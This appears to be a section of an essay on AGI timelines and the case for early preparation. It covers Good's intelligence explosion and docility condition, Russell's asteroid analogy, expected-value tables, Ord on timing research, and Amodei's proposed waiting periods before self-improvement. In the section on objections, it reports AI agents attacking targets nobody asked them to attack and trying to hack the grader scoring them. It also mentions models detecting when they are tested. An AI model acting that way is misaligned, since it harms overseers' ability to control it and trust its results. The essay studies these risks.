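The success of general models since then makes one part of this argument, the recommendation to spread resources more evenly, look weaker. Similar models now write software, translate, hold conversations and prove theorems, and improving a general model has been the easiest way to reach many of the specific goals a pluralist might have chosen. If companies had divided their computing power evenly among separate projects in 2025, they would probably have worse translators and programming assistants today,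 as well as worse general systems.

The objections about meaning and values have held up better. In September 2026, executives announced that AGI had arrived without giving a definition or a test. This is the false appearance of agreement that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warned about. A model's ability to prove theorems also has no bearing on who should decide how it is used.

The success of general models also doesn't show that AGI was a good goal. Developers trained these models to predict text and then to complete tasks with checkable answers, and measured their progress on benchmarks. A company that only wanted a better programming assistant could have done much the same. But some companies paid for very large models before anyone knew how useful they would be, partly because they hoped to reach AGI. If every project had needed a specific use, the field might have stopped earlier.

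For anyone who still wants a single goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. This is a better goal than AGI, but it's at least as vague, and people who disagree about AGI will disagree about it too. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026) concludes that a position paper changes what researchers do when it gives them something concrete to build on, test or contest. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would have met that standard better with a list of specific goals and a way to tell when researchers had reached each one.

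Such a list would have its own bias towards goals that a computer can check, because these are the easiest to specify, and AI is already strongest at them. Nobody has found a convincing way to turn the judgement behind a good evaluation or a well-chosen experiment into a bounded problem.

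## The case for thinking about final outcomes early

A researcher can write a strong chess or translation program without asking who would control a machine that designs machines better than people do. The answer isn't needed until such a machine is close, but by then it may be too late to work one out, because some preparation takes years. If AI went from roughly human level to far beyond it in a few months, people who had waited for proof that AGI had arrived would not have time to prepare. Even a small chance of an early date may therefore justify starting now.

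### Good's condition and Russell's asteroid

Turing said in 1951 that once machine thinking had started, it probably "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The 1965 paper is the famous version of Good's argument, but *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), which also quotes Turing's remark, finds an early version in 1959.

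Good opens his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so he wasn't arguing for delay. The case for early preparation comes from his condition that the machine be docile. If each machine could design its successor within weeks, people would have to know how to keep the first one under control before they switched it on. This argument depends on the assumption that improvement would be fast. METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at twice its old rate is evidence that AI speeds up its own development, but that is far short of an intelligence explosion.

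The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that when to start on a problem depends on how long a solution takes, as well as on when the problem arrives. This applies even if progress in AI is slow. He was replying to Andrew Ng, another computer scientist, who had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. If deflecting it took 40 years, work would have to start by 2029. TIME's *Stuart Russell* recounts a scenario from his book *Human Compatible* in which humanity sends an out-of-office reply to aliens who have emailed to say they will arrive in 30 to 50 years.

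These comparisons show that a distant date is a poor reason to do nothing, but they also make early work look easier to justify than it is. Astronomers would know the asteroid's size, path and arrival date, and could calculate whether a plan to deflect it would work. People preparing for AGI know much less about what is coming and can't be sure that anything they do now will help.

### How small a chance is enough

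Suppose some preparation costs 1 unit now and saves *S* units if AGI arrives by the end of 2039. If the chance of that is *p*, the expected gain is *pS* − 1, so the preparation pays when *p* is greater than 1/*S*. If it saves 20, it pays above a 5% chance. If it saves 3, it pays only above 33%. Four invented forecasters would get these results:

| Forecaster's median date | Chance of AGI by the end of 2039 | Expected gain if it saves 20 | Expected gain if it saves 3 |
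|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 80% | +15 | +1.4 |
| 2045 | 30% | +5 | −0.1 |
| 2060 | 15% | +2 | −0.55 |
| After 2100 | 2% | −0.6 | −0.94 |

The first three forecasters have median dates up to thirty years apart, but all of them should pay for the preparation that saves 20, so they don't need to agree on a date to make that decision. The date matters for the preparation that saves 3, which is worthwhile only for the forecaster who expects AGI in 2030. The LEAP experts' answers imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so they would pay only for the preparation that saves 20.

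This calculation assumes that the preparation is finished before AGI arrives. If it takes five years, somebody who starts at the end of 2026 finishes at the end of 2031, and the work is wasted if AGI comes sooner. Suppose the 2030 forecaster puts 60 of those 80 percentage points before the end of 2031, and the 2045 forecaster puts 10 of the 30 before then. That leaves each with 20 points after that date, so each expects a gain of 3 from the better preparation and a loss of 0.4 from the other. People who expect AGI very soon can therefore have no more reason to start a slow project than people who expect it fifteen years later.

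Most decisions are also between starting now and starting next year, whereas the break-even rule compares starting now with never starting. For a five-year project, a year's delay matters only if AGI arrives during 2032, because otherwise both starts would be too late or both would be in time. A forecaster who gives 2032 a 2.5% chance expects to lose 0.5 units by waiting if the preparation saves 20, and 0.075 if it saves 3. If waiting a year would cut the project's cost by 0.1, because people will know more about what to prepare for, the forecaster should start the project that saves 20 now and wait a year to start the one that saves 3.

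*S* is the least reliable number in the formula. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can use the argument to defend almost any precaution by pointing to a big enough disaster. A saving of a million units, for example, justifies the preparation even at a one-in-a-million chance. But *S* should be the part of the loss that the preparation can be expected to prevent, not the whole loss. If a disaster would destroy 2,000 units and the preparation has a 1% chance of preventing it, *S* is 20. If that chance is 0.1%, *S* is 2 and the threshold rises from 5% to 50%. People can misjudge a safety plan's chance of working by a factor of ten at least as easily as they can the date of AGI, and there are no surveys or prediction markets to correct them.

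### Which work to do first

Preparation includes very different kinds of work, some of which is better done later. Ord set out the considerations in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), an essay on risks that threaten humanity's whole future.

The main reason to wait is that people see distant problems less clearly than near ones, which Ord calls nearsightedness. Somebody who spends a decade making AI safer might learn that AI wasn't the greatest danger, that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth if done later.

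Other work gains from an early start. If a group is heading in the wrong direction, correcting its course sooner helps more. People benefit for longer from training and better organisation if they get them early. Money and the number of supporters can also grow over time. Ord estimated that an investment earning a few percent a year would buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, and that an early hour spent recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of work later, though a movement that grows too fast may collapse or lose sight of its aims. Some research also has what Ord calls serial depth, meaning that it has to go through stages in order and adding people doesn't shorten it much. Ord was least sure about this reason for starting early, because examples from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

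Ord concluded that people should first choose a direction and build up money, skills and influence that they can use for whatever turns out to matter, and leave most of the direct research until later. But he thought a field may need some early research to find out whether a risk is real, or to persuade academics to take it seriously, and that it would be hard to keep a movement going for decades on abstractions.

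This advice depended on a forecast. When Ord gave it in 2014, a survey of 174 experts had put roughly human-level AI at 2040, and the most prominent researchers had put it at 2050. Ord recommended groundwork during "the next decade", which ended in 2024. In the 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord's median date for AI that transforms the world was 2038, with the middle 80% of the probability running from three to a hundred years away. By the 2014 reasoning, much more of the effort should now go into direct work.

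Ord still doesn't think people should give up on slow projects. If a new book has a 1 in 5 chance of coming too late, it keeps 80% of its expected value. People's best option is often several times better than their second best, so Ord guesses that when the best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI. About ten years ago, Allan Dafoe described a new field called AI governance, and Ord didn't know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete for them. It would have been little use if AGI had arrived in 2020, but nobody could have built it in a few months in 2026. This is one success chosen in hindsight, so it doesn't show that such projects usually work.

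Some ideas may also need years of thought. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) gives an example from nuclear disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to get rid of bombers in a way that each could verify. Eventually somebody suggested sawing the aircraft in half and leaving them in view of spy planes. It sounds obvious now, but Ord thinks people come up with ideas like this only after working on a problem for a long time.

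### Objections to speculating

Critics complain that nobody can check speculation about final outcomes, and that it takes effort away from dealing with the harms AI is already doing. Sarma and colleagues add that badly designed early rules can also do harm by favouring large companies over start-ups, getting in the way of people using AI for defence, and discouraging research. Nobody can count the research lost this way, because it never took place.

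Part of the answer is that some of the speculation has come true. Writers on AI risk warned for years that a system trained to get high scores might pursue them in ways that nobody wanted. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader that was scoring them. The old warning and the present harm turned out to be the same problem, so work on one would have helped with the other. This doesn't vindicate the other warnings, and few of the people who made them said which would come true first. Work that has no use until AGI arrives, such as drafting a treaty on superintelligence, does compete with present needs, and its supporters should estimate *S*.

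Early work can also rest on a wrong picture of the technology. Good devoted the 1965 paper to a theory of how groups of brain cells produce thought, which today's engineers don't use. Ball reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei considers the 2023 call to pause AI development premature, because studying the alignment risks of the models of the time (the risks that their aims wouldn't match what people want) was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. If Amodei is right, a lot of careful research had little value, which is consistent with Ord's point about nearsightedness.

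That is a good reason to be wary of early technical research, but institutions depend much less on how the models work. The policy proposal *Radical Optionality* assumes that governments need a long time to build the capacity to govern AI well, so they may have too little time left if they wait until the uncertainty is resolved. An agency that can hire experts and inspect AI companies would be useful under almost any design of AI. Early planners can also be wrong about politics. Ord points out that if AI arrives in 2035, there will probably be different leaders in government and perhaps different companies leading the field, so a plan that depends on the people now in charge may not last.

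The third complaint is that a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising that power to investors. The linguist Emily Bender argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from the start, which John McCarthy and three colleagues used in a grant proposal partly to appeal to funders. Today's companies need far more money than McCarthy's group did. When Anthropic announced in November that it would wait before using its newest models to build better ones, its share price rose by about 8% in early trading, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026).

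We can't tell from the share price why investors bought. The case for cheap and effective preparation doesn't depend on the companies' dates, since LEAP's experts, most of whom have no AI company to promote, give AGI well over a 5% chance of arriving by 2039. The case for expensive preparation is weaker, because it often depends on the earlier dates that company leaders favour. A company can also exaggerate *S* by overstating how much safer the world would be if it reached AGI first.

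### Acting without an agreed date

Sarma and colleagues propose asking which futures are plausible, serious and badly prepared for, rather than when AGI will arrive. Military planners already prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Under this approach, governments would first fund things that are useful no matter when AGI arrives, such as staff who can evaluate AI systems. They would mark other policies as depending on a date and review them when certain events occur.

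The signs to watch for depend on the policy. Security rules should respond to what a model can do in a laboratory, while help for workers can wait for signs of lost jobs. But the programmes that provide this help must already exist by then, because retraining schemes and better unemployment insurance take years to legislate.

The triggers they suggest include AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Outsiders would struggle to tell when the second had happened, given that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The first may be close. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task AI can complete would grow from METR's figure of 27 hours to 80 hours, or two working weeks, in less than six months, at least on tasks with checkable answers and at a 50% success rate.

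A trigger helps only if it leaves enough time to complete the response before the outcome arrives. If Lifland and his co-authors are right that AI will outdo any human research staff in 2027, a trigger that spring would leave months at most. A government could issue an emergency order in that time, but it couldn't set up a new agency. If LEAP's experts are right, it would have decades. So planners can decide what to watch without a date, but they still need some idea of how much time they will have after a trigger.

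Sarma and colleagues also warn against letting these indicators trigger a response automatically. AI has already passed thresholds that would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier, and policy didn't change much after any of them. They would use the indicators to structure regular reviews, without committing to a response in advance. This seems too cautious for the most serious cases. A government that hasn't decided anything beforehand will find it easy to explain each threshold away, and a prepared response can still leave room for judgement.

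Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan put more weight on resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience means limiting the damage when something goes wrong, for example by patching software faster or keeping hospitals running during a cyberattack. They expect highly capable models to be widely available, so they don't want to rely on aligning every model or keeping dangerous ones out of the wrong hands. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* discusses resilience measures that don't require governments to restrict what companies can release, and why governments have been reluctant to pay for them.

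Resilience depends least on a forecast. A hospital that can work without its computers is better off whether the attacker is an AI in 2027 or a criminal gang in 2040. The forecast mostly affects how much to spend and how fast. But resilience assumes that people will still be able to recover, and Good's condition was about a machine that people might not be able to control at all. Someone who sees a real chance of losing control needs other measures as well as resilience.

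Amodei's proposal is meant to slow the approach to that outcome. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had mostly asked for policies that kept options open and prepared for a fast reaction later, and that such policies were no longer enough. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, called for slower progress so that work on risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, set out five principles for legislation. One is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company develops a model with "significantly greater capabilities", during which the company couldn't use that model to improve future ones. A government agency could make the wait much longer.

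Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) says could grow over time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Model to estimate how much later two milestones would arrive:

| Waiting period | Superhuman AI researcher | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
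|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later |

These are medians of wide ranges. The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Anthropic is also delaying a large training run by six weeks, but in Lifland's model this causes a delay of only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues.

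The waiting period doesn't depend on a date, because only a big jump in AI progress triggers it. Waits would come more often if progress sped up and would stop if it stalled. But someone has to be able to tell when one model is significantly better than another. If the threshold were a 10% improvement over the previous model, a company could release five models in a row that each improve by 9%, end up with one more than 50% better than the original, and never have to wait. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed a wait, but would still have to choose what to measure.

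Critics mostly object that the wait is too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) supposes that AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level once it starts improving itself, so six 14-day waits would total 84 days. He compares this to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, when the driver ought to stop. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China, but Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

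Amodei and Lifland both think AI that automates its own research may be near, so their dispute is largely about how long preparation takes. Amodei believes that people can make the risks very small with the right choices. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slowdown, and doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI. If Lifland is right, a 90-day wait is useful practice but far too short. Forecasters have put a lot of effort into estimating when AGI will arrive and very little into estimating how long preparation would take, although Russell's argument depends on both estimates.

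### Turning an outcome into a subproblem

No experiment today can show whether AI will one day build its own successors without human help. Kapoor and colleagues tested one part of that question, whether AI agents can do open-ended research now. They had agents produce papers, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. The researchers plan to repeat the test regularly as the models improve.

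Like chess, this test is a subproblem, but the researchers chose it because of a worry about the final outcome. It also gives forecasters a prediction to commit to. Anyone who expects AI to outdo human research staff in 2027 should expect reviewers to start accepting the papers very soon, and should say what they will conclude if that doesn't happen. An accepted paper wouldn't prove that AI can run a whole research programme, but it would be evidence against the view that current methods can't do open-ended work.

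Researchers can break up Good's condition in the same way. They can't test whether an ultraintelligent machine would be docile, but they can check whether today's agents attack systems that nobody asked them to attack, and whether a remedy that works on one model still works on the next, more capable one. A waiting period would give them a fixed time to do this before the new model starts helping to build its successor. The answers may not carry over to much more capable machines, especially if a model can detect when it is being tested. But if a remedy fails on the next model, its designers will learn that within months, rather than spend a decade on the wrong problem as the researcher in Ord's example does.
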